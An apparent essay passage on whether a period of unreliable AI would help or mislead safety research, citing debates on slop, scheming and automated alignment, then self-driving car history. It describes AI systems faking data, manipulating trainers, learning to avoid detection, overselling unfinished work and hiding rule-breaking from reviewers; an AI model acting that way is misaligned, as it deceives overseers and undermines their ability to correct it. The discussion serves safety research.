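Steven Byrnes, another safety researcher, accepts in *“Endgame Safety” for AGI* that some safety work is possible only near the end of AGI development. For example, an engineer can't check what a bug in a particular line of a dangerous system's code would do until that code exists. In a separate forum discussion, Byrnes said it wouldn't be very surprising if 90% of all useful hours of safety work came then.

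Byrnes nevertheless thinks people draw the wrong conclusions from this. He compares bringing the final stage forward by some number of years, so that the real work can begin, to having every safety researcher hibernate for that long, since they could have spent those years on other problems and still done the final work afterwards. A commenter objected that hardly anyone makes the argument in this form. Byrnes then added a more sensible version, in which an earlier final stage also lasts longer because less spare computing power has built up to speed it along. He rejects that version too, because it relies on guessing which shortages will hold back progress, and in what order.

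Byrnes says the other mistake is to assume that researchers near the end will be better placed in every way. They will know more about the systems, but they may have little time before someone less careful deploys one. Hiring a hundred times as many people won't make the work go a hundred times faster, and the extra people will need training. New concepts take years to develop and sometimes decades to gain acceptance, as evolution and plate tectonics did. Researchers might also discover, too late to start again, that the whole approach to building AI was wrong, or they might settle for a patch that only hides the problem.

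An unreliable phase would ease the shortage of time, the strongest of these worries, by giving researchers years instead of months with fairly advanced systems. But Byrnes also argued, in reply to Shlegeris, that if takeoff lasts *N* years and the safety research takes *N* + 1, the outcome is bad however large *N* is. For example, if a conceptual problem takes eight years of sequential steps to solve, a five-year phase is long enough only if researchers start at least three years before it begins.

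It is uncertain how much of the research is like this. Ord also counted long chains of dependent steps as a reason to start early, but was less sure of this than of the other considerations. The business examples Ord knew of suggested delays of a couple of years at most. If safety research is similar, a five-year phase would be plenty. If it is more like the acceptance of plate tectonics, the phase would mainly help with work that people had already begun.

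### Counting researcher-years

A simple model shows how these considerations trade off. Suppose that dangerous AI is due in five years and that 100 researchers work on safety throughout. Each researcher produces one unit of useful work a year without relevant systems, meaning ones similar enough to the dangerous kind to be worth studying, and three units a year with them.

If relevant systems are available only in the last of five years, the researchers produce 400 units of useful work in the first four years and 300 in the fifth, or 700 in total. If an unreliable phase makes such systems available throughout, the researchers produce 300 units every year, or 1,500 in total. The phase more than doubles the useful work even though the danger arrives on the same date.

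This gain could disappear in two ways. First, the phase might make the danger arrive sooner. At 300 units a year, the researchers need two years and four months to produce 700 units, so the gain disappears if the danger comes about 2.7 years early. Second, the researchers might spend their time on faults that the next generation of systems would not have had anyway. If more than 53% of their effort during the phase goes to such faults, they produce fewer than 700 useful units.

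Both losses can also occur together. If the danger comes one year early, the researchers produce 1,200 units and can waste at most 42% of their effort. If it comes two years early, they can waste at most 22%.

All the inputs are guesses. The number of researchers doesn't affect either break-even point, since it multiplies both totals equally. The factor of three, which matters much more, is a cautious reading of Cotton-Barratt and Ord's "several times". Ord's "less than a tenth" would imply a factor of more than ten.

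| Value of a year with relevant systems | Units without the phase | Units with the phase | Gain disappears if danger comes early by | Or if wasted effort exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 550 | 750 | 1.3 years | 27% |
| 2 | 600 | 1,000 | 2 years | 40% |
| 3 | 700 | 1,500 | 2.7 years | 53% |
| 10 | 1,400 | 5,000 | 3.6 years | 72% |

The break-even points never exceed four years and 80%, however high the factor is, because the researchers would have had one year with relevant systems anyway. If the factor is close to one, almost any acceleration or wasted effort cancels the gain.

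Assuming a constant 100 researchers probably understates the benefit. If warning shots and commercial work doubled that number throughout the phase, the total would be 3,000 units, and there would still be a net gain unless the danger came at least 3.8 years early. However, newcomers might be less productive, and many would work on problems that companies were going to solve anyway. The model should count that work as wasted effort.

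The model also treats a unit of work as equally valuable whenever it happens and whatever came before. In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) built a more detailed model for funders of safety work, which includes diminishing returns to research and a possible "fire alarm" that reveals the arrival date shortly before dangerous AI appears. Even with the possibility of a late alarm, they tentatively concluded that funders should spend at least 5% of their capital each year, when the actual rate was at most 3%.

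If each extra unit adds less than the one before, 1,500 units are worth more than 700 but less than 2.1 times as much, and the break-even points do not change. Work that has to happen in sequence is a more serious problem. If one essential piece of research takes seven years, neither 700 nor 1,500 units will be enough, and a phase that brings the danger forward makes matters worse.

### If the phase changes the date of danger

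Christiano and the critic both estimated how much ChatGPT accelerated AI development. Even at the critic's upper figure of 16 weeks, an acceleration of 2.7 years would take nearly nine events of that size. But an unreliable phase would be a much larger event than the release of one chatbot, because AI would be changing whole industries and doing part of the research on its own successors. An acceleration of two or three years is therefore quite possible.

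Some people think faster AI progress now is partly offset by the slower progress it causes later. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), a post by the AI safety company Conjecture, argues against this idea on the grounds that small early advances can bring catastrophe much closer. It says people should demand overwhelming evidence before advancing AI for the sake of safety. A forum comment replied with a rough estimate that if AI looks a year more advanced today, dangerous AI might come only half a year sooner, because chips, investment and the training of new researchers also take time. Researchers would then lose a year now and gain half a year later, and would break even if a later year were worth twice as much as a present one.

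With the model's factor of three, they would gain the equivalent of half a present-day year. But the half-year they get back is as much of a guess as the factor. Another commenter mentioned preliminary, unpublished data in which a large advance in a technology didn't seem to slow its later progress. If AI is like that, researchers get nothing back. The commenter who proposed the trade also thought that faster progress had probably become harmful, on balance, around the time of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The argument makes acceleration look less harmful but doesn't clearly make it worthwhile. It seems reasonable for Conjecture to demand strong evidence from anyone who wants to start the phase early on purpose.

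Researchers get much more done if the phase delays dangerous AI. Suppose relevant systems arrive after four years, as they would have without the phase, but remaining errors delay dangerous AI by five years. The researchers then produce 400 units before the systems arrive and 1,800 afterwards, or 2,200 in total. They could waste 83% of their effort after the systems arrive and still match the original 700. A one-year delay would bring the total to 1,000. This gain doesn't depend on later years being worth more than earlier ones, because the researchers have more years to work.

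The rest of society would also have more time. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* argues that if AI at the current level has time to spread through the economy, governments might use it to make better decisions and be better prepared when rapid progress begins. It also predicts more misinformation and more people able to develop biological weapons, but concludes that the benefits outweigh the harms.

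An extra year is worth most when safety research is making steady progress. Bostrom calculates in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) how long to wait before launching superintelligence if the only concern is the welfare of people alive now, who would keep dying of other causes during the wait. The longest waits make sense when safety research reduces the risk fairly slowly but still makes real progress. A short wait is enough if research reduces the risk very quickly, and waiting is mostly pointless if research barely reduces it. For many of the parameter values Bostrom tried, the best plan was to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. An unreliable phase that delayed the danger would work somewhat like such a pause, except that nobody would have chosen its length, and it could end before the research was finished.

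## Arguments that an unreliable period would distract or mislead them

In the researcher-year model, the worst a project can do is waste time, and the gain from the phase disappears if researchers waste a little over half of their effort. Real research can do more harm, because a study that wrongly convinces a company that its next system is safe may lead the company to release a system it would otherwise have held back. If each misleading unit of work cancels out a sound one, the gain disappears once 27% of the work is misleading.

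Skeptics worry that during an unreliable period, researchers would study the wrong kind of system, fix faults that companies would have fixed anyway, be reassured by patches that only hide problems, or accept AI-written research that is persuasive but wrong.

### Studying the wrong kind of system

Thane Ruthenis argues in *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* (2023) that the fear of AI takeover originally came from observing people, who can plot in private and deceive each other. A much cleverer system with the same abilities would be frightening. Some researchers had argued that language models showed no sign of hidden plotting, and that advanced AI would therefore be safer than people feared. Ruthenis agrees that the models show no sign of it, but concludes that they are not on the way to human-like general intelligence. Ruthenis compares studying them to learn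 about dangerous AI with studying gorilla brains to prepare for a debate on moral philosophy with a human.

Ruthenis thinks these systems are safe and limited for the same reason, so anyone who removes the limits also removes the safety. In the post's main scenario, a developer correctly concludes that the current type of AI can't scheme. The developer later finds a small design change that gets around a limitation, doesn't notice that the safety argument depended on that limitation, and confidently scales up a dangerous system.

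If this is right, there may be almost no unreliable phase, because AI that was harmless for this reason couldn't transform science either. Ruthenis predicted that language models of any size would not make stellar scientific discoveries. AI's recent results in mathematics are evidence against this. Ruthenis could answer that today's agents are no longer the plain language models of 2023, but in that case the switch from safe to dangerous systems might already have begun.

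Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, objected in the comments that AI need not be smarter than people to be transformative. A well-aligned system with the abilities of a human researcher, running cheaply at a hundred times the speed, could do more alignment work in a year than people have done so far. Greenblatt also saw about a 15% chance that AI could automate research while doing all its serious planning in written reasoning that people could read. Even if researchers learn little from watching ordinary chatbots, they can learn more from careful experiments on models they have deliberately given a dangerous trait. Ruthenis conceded that the title might not have been accurate, and that current systems provide some data on how training shapes a model.

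*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* argues that people may never have to align superintelligence themselves. They would have to align AI that is not much smarter than they are, and could then leave the harder problem to thousands of fast copies of it. In that case, weak systems would be close to the right thing to study, because the next step up is small. But there may be many steps, and if each generation has a 95% chance of aligning the next correctly, ten generations in a row will all succeed only about 60% of the time.

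A safety method that works on early AI might also stop working as AI improves. *The Case Against AI Control Research* (Wentworth, 2025) gives the example of reading a model's written reasoning. If developers improve AI by making this reasoning vastly longer, it could resemble the records of a whole society. Nobody could read it all, and samples might reveal little about what the system as a whole was doing, much as a charity's endless internal discussions of poverty don't show that it is reducing poverty.

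Researchers could test for this problem by applying a method built for one model, such as a lie detector, unchanged to each new model. If it kept working through several changes of design, that would suggest weak systems are reasonable stand-ins for stronger ones, while having to rebuild it every time would make Ruthenis's worry look more serious. Even after many successes, there would be some doubt about whether the method would work on the first system capable of taking control.

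### Fixing what companies would fix anyway

If a company would fix a fault in its chatbot within a year because customers complain, a safety researcher who publishes a fix after nine months only makes the chatbot slightly better for three months. Shlegeris's advice to work on what companies will neglect would avoid this waste. Wei Dai, who has written about AI risk for many years, thinks working on problems that companies would fix anyway can also do harm.

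*Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (Dai, 2025) calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough that they are unlikely to deploy an AI while it remains unsolved. An illegible problem is obscure or easy to overlook, so they may deploy the AI anyway. Solving a legible problem therefore brings deployment closer and leaves less time to work on the illegible ones. Dai concludes that making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it. Dai's list *Problems I've tried to legibilize* includes people's tendency to neglect risks while trying to do good, and the need for AI to be good at philosophy if it is to help with safety research. Customers are unlikely to complain about either. An unreliable phase would produce many legible problems, which might distract researchers from the illegible ones.

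Dai's argument that this work is harmful assumes that leaders delay deployment when they see a problem. A commenter doubted this because the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". If visible faults don't delay deployment, fixing them doesn't speed it up and at worst wastes some of the researcher's time.

Some of the apparent waste may also be useful practice. Dai describes Christiano as defending RLHF on the grounds that researchers may need to learn to align current models before they can align systems whose answers are too hard for people to judge. Dai asks in response whether there are even less legible problems that would be safer and more valuable to work on.

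Safety researchers would waste less effort if they knew which faults companies were going to fix. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), Greenblatt found that Anthropic's models often oversold unfinished work and failed to mention problems, mostly on large or difficult tasks that were hard to check. Greenblatt gave a 70% chance that this behaviour would be much reduced within a year on tasks of similar relative difficulty, and a 45% chance that it would almost disappear. But Greenblatt thought something similar was very likely to persist on tasks where human experts often disagree and no program can check the result. If these predictions are right, a safety researcher who spent 2026 studying overselling in big software projects was probably duplicating the companies' work, while one who studied it in conceptual research probably wasn't.

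People can check some of this in hindsight. If a fault disappears just as fast from the products of companies that ignored the safety research as from those that used it, the research was probably unnecessary. The researchers were right to work on a fault if it survives several generations of products despite customers' complaints. Faults that customers never notice will be the hardest to judge, because nobody will know whether they have gone.

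### Patches that seem to work

Karnofsky's *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* (2023) tells a story in which small successes mislead almost everyone, although he thinks the details are very unlikely to come true. The story starts with customer-service AI that gives false information about products, offers dangerous advice or insults people. Companies train their systems not to do these things, and the problems become much rarer. Some observers conclude that the market takes care of safety, because a company needs a safe product to stay in business.

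The incidents become more serious as AI improves. Some systems fake data to make their new algorithms look good, and companies use the algorithms for a while before finding out. When companies tell systems to make money, some break into bank accounts and steal it. Others form relationships with their trainers and manipulate them into giving positive feedback.

Companies respond by recreating these situations and training against the bad behaviour, and the incidents become rarer again. But the systems are learning to avoid getting caught. When a worried employee objects to building a bigger model, a colleague extends the line on a chart of falling incidents and predicts that a large enough model will have essentially none.

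A fall in the number of incidents people notice could mean that AI systems are behaving better or that they are hiding their misbehaviour better. Suppose AI systems cause 1,000 incidents a month and people notice half of them. After a round of training, people notice only 20. The systems might now cause 40 incidents, with people still noticing half, or they might still cause 1,000, with people noticing one in fifty. Karnofsky calls this the Lance Armstrong problem, after the cyclist who seemed unusually clean while many of his rivals failed drug tests.

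An unreliable phase could make researchers more likely to mistake a fall in detected misbehaviour for an improvement in safety. Clumsy systems hide their misbehaviour badly, so a fall in the number of detected incidents in the early years would mostly reflect real improvement. Researchers would learn to trust this count, perhaps for good reasons, and a longer phase would give them a longer record to cite in its favour. They might then go on trusting it after systems had become good enough at hiding misbehaviour to make it worthless.

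On the other hand, people can rule out scheming in clumsy systems in a way that they can't in skilful ones. Greenblatt compares two imaginary places, Easyland, where AI doesn't scheme, and Lurkville, where it schemes but is waiting for its chance. They look the same from outside, but people could know they were in Easyland if they were confident that their AI was too incompetent to scheme without getting caught. So people might be right to feel reassured during the unreliable period, provided that they don't extend that reassurance to later, more competent systems.

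Karnofsky also accepts that the case for worry is far from conclusive and that this kind of training might work. Even a system that misbehaved only when it expected to escape detection could be useful, if auditors were likely to catch deception in enough situations.

Developers could measure how many incidents their monitors miss by planting some and counting how many the monitors find. If the monitors find half of the planted incidents both before and after training, the fall from 500 reported incidents to 20 is probably real. But people would design the planted incidents and might make them easier to spot than the ones AI hides. Developers could also record how incidents come to light. Investigators did not establish that Armstrong had used drugs until more than five years after his last Tour de France win. If serious AI incidents increasingly turned up late and by accident, the falling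 count would be a bad sign.

### Research that persuades but is wrong

Wentworth describes what he considers the typical path to disaster, in a simplified world with only two important stages of AI. The first is transformative AI at roughly human level, and the second is superintelligence, which will probably kill or permanently disempower people unless someone has solved some hard alignment problems beforehand. People don't know how to solve these problems, so they hope the earlier AI will solve them.

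In Wentworth's story, an AI company builds the first kind of AI, and its alignment team asks for a way to align superintelligence. The AI produces slop, a proposal that looks fine at first glance. The team can't test it by building a superintelligence, because a failed test could kill everyone. The team's experience is with much weaker systems, so its members have little idea what a real solution would look like. The company concludes that it has solved the problem, lets the AI improve itself, and discovers the mistake too late or never.

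In this scenario, no AI is trying to deceive anyone. Wentworth considers 2% to 20% a sensible range for the chance that early transformative AI successfully schemes against people, but thinks most of the danger comes from later systems that people wrongly believe they can handle. Confirming that the early AI isn't scheming would give limited reassurance, because an AI with no hidden aims can still be wrong.

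An unreliable period could undermine safety research in several ways. The AI might flatter a safety team by finding clever arguments for the team's favourite ideas. The team might ask the AI to look for flaws in its proposal and get reassuring arguments with subtle errors. A large company might implement a simplified version of a good solution that leaves out the essential part. Or its leaders might want only the appearance of safety research, in which case even excellent research would not help.

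Part of the argument is again that checkers are imperfect, but here there are also very few correct answers to find. If convincing wrong proposals are a hundred times as common as real solutions, a proposal that convinces the team will be a real solution only about 1% of the time. A better AI would find real solutions more often, but it might also be better at producing convincing wrong ones.

The argument is compatible with AI systems doing impressive work in other fields. When a reader asked whether people would also see these systems solve old puzzles in physics or biology, Wentworth expected that they would, but that the same systems would produce slop about alignment, because training rewards correct answers where people can check them and pleasing answers elsewhere.

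Greenblatt holds a similar view and calls the resulting world "Slopolis". Greenblatt is more optimistic than Wentworth that some AI company employees will notice the problem and that people can reduce it, but also thinks companies are biased against noticing it.

### Whether slop is just weakness

Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, found Wentworth's argument plausible and concluded in early 2025 that safety researchers should help make AI less sloppy, even if this also sped up AI progress. Demski imagined someone inventing a technique that lets a model use whatever it knows in almost every context where the knowledge is relevant. If the inventor keeps the technique secret, a model two years later produces superhumanly skillful arguments for inadequate safety measures, and people adopt the measures. If the inventor publishes it, AI advances faster, but the later model gives realistic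 assessments of safety proposals.

Demski's own experience comes from asking models for new mathematical proofs. The models gave plausible answers that assumed the conclusion, and the flaws took longer to find in better models. AI has since become far better at proofs, which is broadly consistent with the general worry because a program can check a proof.

Steven Byrnes objected that an AI that produces slop is an AI that doesn't work very well. If its safety ideas sound good but don't work, its ideas for improving itself should fail in the same way, and the company in Wentworth's story would have no self-improvement to increase. Byrnes also thought the main obstacle to dangerous AI was AI's inability to understand complicated subjects correctly, which a cure for slop would more or less remove. Reducing slop would then bring useful AI and dangerous AI closer by the same amount.

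Demski replied that people can quickly test the short-term effects of a proposed improvement but not its long-term effects. A sloppy AI might suggest a hundred changes to its own design, of which 95 do nothing and are discarded. The other five raise its test scores, and one of those might cause trouble that nobody notices for a year. So the AI can still improve itself, but people have no equally quick test for its ideas about how a superintelligence will behave.

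*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (Griffin, 2026), a note by a researcher at the UK government's AI Security Institute, supports Demski on this point. It describes training an AI to make money, first with a pretend trading account, then with a real one, and finally by raising the value of a whole company. Each step gives more realistic feedback at somewhat greater risk, but failure is survivable even at the last step. With superintelligence, failing a realistic test would be catastrophic, and the safe tests may measure the wrong thing. A commenter on the note was less worried, because AI has so far improved in small steps and the gaps between models are shrinking.

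Byrnes expected AI to learn to build superintelligence before it could align one, partly because trial and error works for building it. He thought it hardly mattered whether the AI failed at alignment by producing slop or by admitting that it didn't know, since companies would go ahead either way. Some people already believe, wrongly in his view, that they have solved alignment, and AI had no part in persuading them.

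Demski disagreed about the admission, arguing that a company might stop if its AI said "I don't know" but probably wouldn't if the AI gave a convincing answer. But Demski accepted that sharing almost any useful advance with the leading companies would be a bad idea if they wouldn't care whether their own AI thought it was safe to proceed.

They also disagreed about how much a technique would speed up helpful AI relative to dangerous AI. Another participant suggested that it might bring AI that helps safety research three days closer for each day it brought dangerous AI closer. Byrnes thought the ratio was one to one. If researchers do three times as much work once they have helpful AI, as in the researcher-year model, then at three to one each researcher gains the equivalent of three ordinary days of work for each day dangerous AI comes sooner. At one to one, each loses the equivalent of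 one day. They break even at one and a half to one, so Demski's proposal needs some advantage, though not a very large one.

Another of Byrnes's reasons for patience was that any route to superintelligence has to include AI that reasons better about unfamiliar problems, so developers will fix slop whether or not safety researchers help. Demski replied that until they do, a sloppy system can excel at everything people know how to test and then fail abruptly on problems just beyond those tests, and people who have seen only its successes will trust it too far.

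Demski's explanation of how sloppy AI can improve AI seems convincing. It weakens the case for counting on the unreliable phase, because that phase could end while AI-written safety research was still mostly slop. It is much less clear that safety researchers should try to reduce slop themselves. A technique that greatly reduced errors in hard-to-check research but barely sped up AI development would be good evidence for Demski's proposal. If every technique that reduced those errors quickly became a standard part of building stronger models, that would support Byrnes's view.

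### Why reviewers might miss the errors

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the AI Security Institute describe in more detail how slop could get past careful reviewers. They consider a chain of AI systems in which each generation helps people study the next. Before each handover, people and AI combine all their research into an estimate of how likely the new system is to be scheming, which means secretly pursuing its own aims. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this estimate could be badly wrong even if the AI doing the research is not sabotaging it.

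Human research has errors too, and human judges can be wrong for a long time. Most physicists in the 19th century believed in the aether, a substance that was supposed to carry light, until experiments and then the theory of relativity forced them to give it up. Alignment researchers may not get that kind of correction in time, because people might discover the error only after deploying the dangerous system. Bowkis and colleagues also give five reasons why errors in AI research may be harder to spot than errors in human research:

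- Training rewards AI for work that people approve of, so the errors that remain are mostly the kind that people miss.
- AI can make mistakes that no human colleague would make, and reviewers may not think to look for them. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model it is testing that this is a test.
- AI agents have more in common with each other than human researchers do, including their training data and often their entire network, so they may all make the same mistake.
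- Agents produce far more research than people do, and the links between thousands of studies are hard to trace. Reviewers may also feel pressure to hurry.
- A method for aligning superintelligence may depend on arguments that people can't follow at all.

Errors that studies share can spoil a safety estimate even if each study is sound on its own. Suppose reviewers initially put the chance that a new system is scheming at 50%. An honest system would pass all ten of their tests, while a scheming one would have a 50% chance of passing each. If the tests are independent, a scheming system passes all ten only once in 1,024 times, so a perfect score lowers the probability of scheming to about 0.1%.

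Suppose that all ten tests rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave. If the theory has a 10% chance of being wrong, and a scheming system would pass every test in that case, the probability of scheming after ten passes is about 9%. A hundred more tests based on the same theory would leave it at about 9%. A reader of the paper compared this to the pricing of mortgage investments before 2008. Analysts had used data from a period when house prices only rose to estimate how often loans would fail together, and more data from that period would not have helped.

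A commenter on the paper's online summary, *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, expects reviewers to protect themselves by trusting AI research less. Reviewers will know that some of it is slop, even if they can't tell which parts, so millions of AI-written papers may change their minds only as much as thousands of human-written ones would. The main harm would then be lost productivity, and the unreliable phase would help less than people hoped without misleading them much.

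This is probably the best reply to the slop argument, but a simple discount isn't enough. In the example, a reviewer who counted ten AI studies as three would estimate an 11% chance of scheming, close to the correct 9%. With 100 studies, the same reviewer would count 30 and become almost certain the system was safe. Reviewers would need to limit how much similar studies could persuade them, however many there were. They would also need to want the right answer, and a company losing a race might not want it.

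Researchers also disagree about how much research is open to these errors. Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research* that much experimental alignment work resembles normal science, which people have a good record of judging. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes work that is even easier to judge, in which agents tried to fix one known alignment failure at a time and each fix was tested on benchmarks chosen in advance. The experimenters found and excluded cheating in 2.4% of cases, including some that involved hiding a rule-breaking step from an automated reviewer. That rate is low, but it includes only detected cheating on problems with a clear score.

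Bowkis and colleagues propose experiments that come closer to the hard cases. One is to give agents the notes and code from a research project that finished after the agents' training data ends, and see whether they reach the same results as the human researchers. In another, an agent hides errors in a collection of papers and a team of reviewers tries to find them with AI help. The slop argument would be weaker if reviewers found nearly all the errors, including those in conceptual work, and kept doing so as the agents improved. If they found fewer errors with each new generation of agents while becoming more confident in the results, Wentworth's story would look much more likely.

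## Autonomous driving: forecasts, delays and deployment up to 2026

The length of an unreliable phase would depend partly on how quickly developers can remove the last errors from a system that already works most of the time. Self-driving cars are a well-documented example of this problem. Engineers had a van steering itself in the 1980s, and companies promised driverless taxis for around 2020. In late 2026 such taxis carry hundreds of thousands of passengers a week, but only in certain cities.

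### From the first van to the near-perfect ride

Carnegie Mellon University built NavLab, a self-driving van, in 1986. The university's Robotics Institute describes the van's racks of computers, laser scanners and colour cameras in *Autonomous "Self-Driving" Vehicles*. *The First Autonomous Cars* (Deslauriers, 2016) reports that the van took a few more years to become fully functional, and even then could travel only short distances at up to 32 km/h.

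In July 1995 two Carnegie Mellon researchers rode a later vehicle from Pittsburgh to San Diego. It steered itself for 2,800 of the 2,850 miles, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Look, Ma, No Hands* (2015). The researchers took the wheel when new road surface had no lane markings, or when shadows or a low sun confused the software. They also worked the throttle and brake throughout, according to Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Navlab 5*. Dean Pomerleau, one of the two, recalled that the team had expected fully autonomous driving in 10 to 20 years.

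By about 2014, a self-driving car could complete a whole ride without a mistake. Andrej Karpathy, who later led Tesla's self-driving software, rode around Palo Alto at about that time in a car from the Google project that became Waymo. He remembers the ride as basically perfect, and he thought then that the technology was very close. Waymo first let the general public hail cars with nobody at the wheel in 2020, and only in part of the Phoenix area.

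### What companies forecast

Between 2015 and 2019, company leaders made many confident forecasts. MyJoyOnline reported on a talk by Chris Urmson, who ran Google's project, and Electrek (2016) printed a press release from Ford. Waymo (2018) announced plans for a large fleet of Jaguar I-PACE cars. In May 2019, the roboticist Rodney Brooks collected Elon Musk's forecasts for Tesla in a sceptical blog post, *AGI Has Been Delayed*.

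| Year | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Urmson's team would make sure his 11-year-old son never had to take a driving test, due in four and a half years | In 2019 Waymo's Phoenix trial admitted only 400 approved people |
| 2015 | Teslas would have "complete autonomy" by 2017 | Tesla started a small robotaxi service in 2025 |
| 2016 | A Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by 2017 | It had not done so by May 2019 |
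| 2016 | Ford would deliver a high-volume driverless car for ride sharing in 2021 | Ford gave up on the project in 2022 |
| 2018 | Waymo would add up to 20,000 Jaguars "in the next few years", enough for a million trips a day | Waymo had roughly 4,000 cars in mid-2026 and gave about 70,000 rides a day |
| 2019 | A million Teslas would be able to drive without anyone paying attention in 2020 | None could |

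Jaguar Land Rover (2018) said it would build the 20,000 cars in the Waymo plan during the first two years of production.

Ford had relied on Argo AI, a company it owned jointly with Volkswagen. Smart Cities Dive reported that when Ford invested in 2017, it expected to sell "Level 4" technology by 2021. Level 4 cars need no driver within a limited area or set of conditions. Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo in October 2022. Fortune (2022) reported that Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, told investors that profitable driverless cars at scale were "a long way off". Uber had already sold its self-driving unit, nearly three years after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018.

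Pessimists also made mistakes. Brooks correctly predicted that there would be no Tesla taxis without safety drivers at the end of 2020, but he also quoted Urmson's 2019 forecast that driverless cars would spread "over the next 30 to 50 years" as evidence that the technology was decades away. A reader pointed to other interviews from the same spring, in which Urmson expected small deployments within five years and a gradual spread after that. The small deployments arrived on time, although another of Urmson's forecasts, tens of thousands of vehicles within five years, was much too high.

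Farley's remark came just before Waymo's fastest growth. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reported that Waymo grew from 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, and projected a million a week by early 2026 if growth continued at the same rate. TechYes (2026), a minor news site, reported that the actual figure was about 500,000 in May 2026.

### Cruise

Waymo's main American rival was Cruise, a General Motors company that investors once valued at $30 billion. In 2023 it had about 400 cars in San Francisco and 200 in Texas and Arizona. That August, California let both companies charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours.

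On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked but hit her too. The Cruise software wrongly classified this as a side impact. The car then tried to pull over, which is a sensible response to most minor collisions, and dragged the woman about 20 feet.

Three weeks later, California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of withholding video of the dragging. Cruise then stopped driverless operations nationwide and never resumed public rides without a driver. General Motors ended the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it, and cited the time and money needed to expand. Losing the regulator's trust probably harmed Cruise at least as much as the crash itself, which was a freak event.

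### Why the last part took so long

Most people never see another car throw a pedestrian into their path, but a large fleet will eventually encounter almost everything. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) equates 220 million miles with more than 250 human lifetimes of driving, or a little under 900,000 miles each. Waymo has also said its cars drive over 4 million miles a week. At that rate, something that happens to a person once in a lifetime of driving happens to the fleet four or five times a week.

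A small fleet takes much longer to encounter such events. Waymo reported in February 2023 that its cars had driven their first million miles with nobody at the wheel (Waymo, 2023), which is little more than one person drives in a lifetime. It had driven many more miles with safety drivers and in simulation, but engineers can only simulate events they have thought of or already seen.

Measuring safety also takes a great many miles. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, shows how to calculate the number. Let *R* be the target probability of driving one mile without a fatality. If a fleet drives *n* miles without a fatality, the confidence that it meets the target is *C* = 1 − *R*^*n*. Reaching confidence *C* therefore takes *n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(*R*) miles without a fatality.

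The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013, so *R* is 0.9999999891. For 95% confidence, dividing ln(0.05), or about −3.0, by ln(*R*), or about −0.0000000109, gives 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

This is the easiest case, because it assumes that nobody dies. To estimate a death rate like that of human drivers to within 20%, researchers would need to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles. Less serious events need far fewer miles because they are more common. *The State of Modeling, Simulation, and Data Utilization within Industry* (2019) reprints the main results:

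| | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Miles with no such event, to show a rate no higher than that | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Miles to estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Miles to show a rate 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

By the same arithmetic, good demonstrations reveal little about safety. A car that injured someone every 10,000 miles would be about 130 times as dangerous as the average American driver, but it would still complete 99.8% of 20-mile demonstrations without hurting anyone.

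Other evidence can reduce the mileage needed to show that a design is safe. If engineers already have good reasons to trust the design, 69 million miles without a death might be enough, instead of 275 million, according to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020). But the paper finds that the required mileage becomes prohibitive once deaths occur at about the expected rate. Showing that a fleet is safer than human drivers also takes fewer miles if it is far safer than if it is 20% safer.

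Waymo tests each city separately because safety in one doesn't guarantee safety in the next. Digital Journal's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026) describes the first steps as mapping the streets and driving with specialists at the wheel. The specialists later leave the cars. Holt's *Waymo will soon go fully autonomous in four more cities* (2026) reported in July that Waymo planned this step for San Diego, Las Vegas, Tampa and Denver, and the specialists have since left the cars there. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) shows that the Dallas service opened to invited riders in February and to everyone in August, when the airport and freeways still needed their own driverless tests.

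Companies also need regulators' permission to operate. California's utilities commission decides where Waymo can carry paying passengers, and in August 2026 it approved service in Sacramento, San Diego, and more of the Bay Area and Los Angeles (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*). A state can withdraw permission quickly, as Cruise's suspension showed.

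Cost was a large part of Ford's decision. The Robot Report quotes Ford's explanation that reliable, cheap sensors did not yet exist and that the software had to run on limited computing power without draining an electric car's battery. Waymo only recently began carrying passengers in a cheaper vehicle, the Ojai. It had about 300 of them in August 2026, according to ChinaTechNews' *Waymo Rolls Out Next-Gen Robotaxi in Major U.S. Cities* (2026).

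### Rides, cities and remote help in late 2026

Waymo gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week. Hubbard (2026) analysed these figures from company filings to the state in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. September was a record month, with 50% more rides than a year earlier, but weekly rides were only about 8% above their April peak. In the third quarter, the cars drove 47.9% of their miles without a passenger. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, or that cars may have been preparing to serve new areas.

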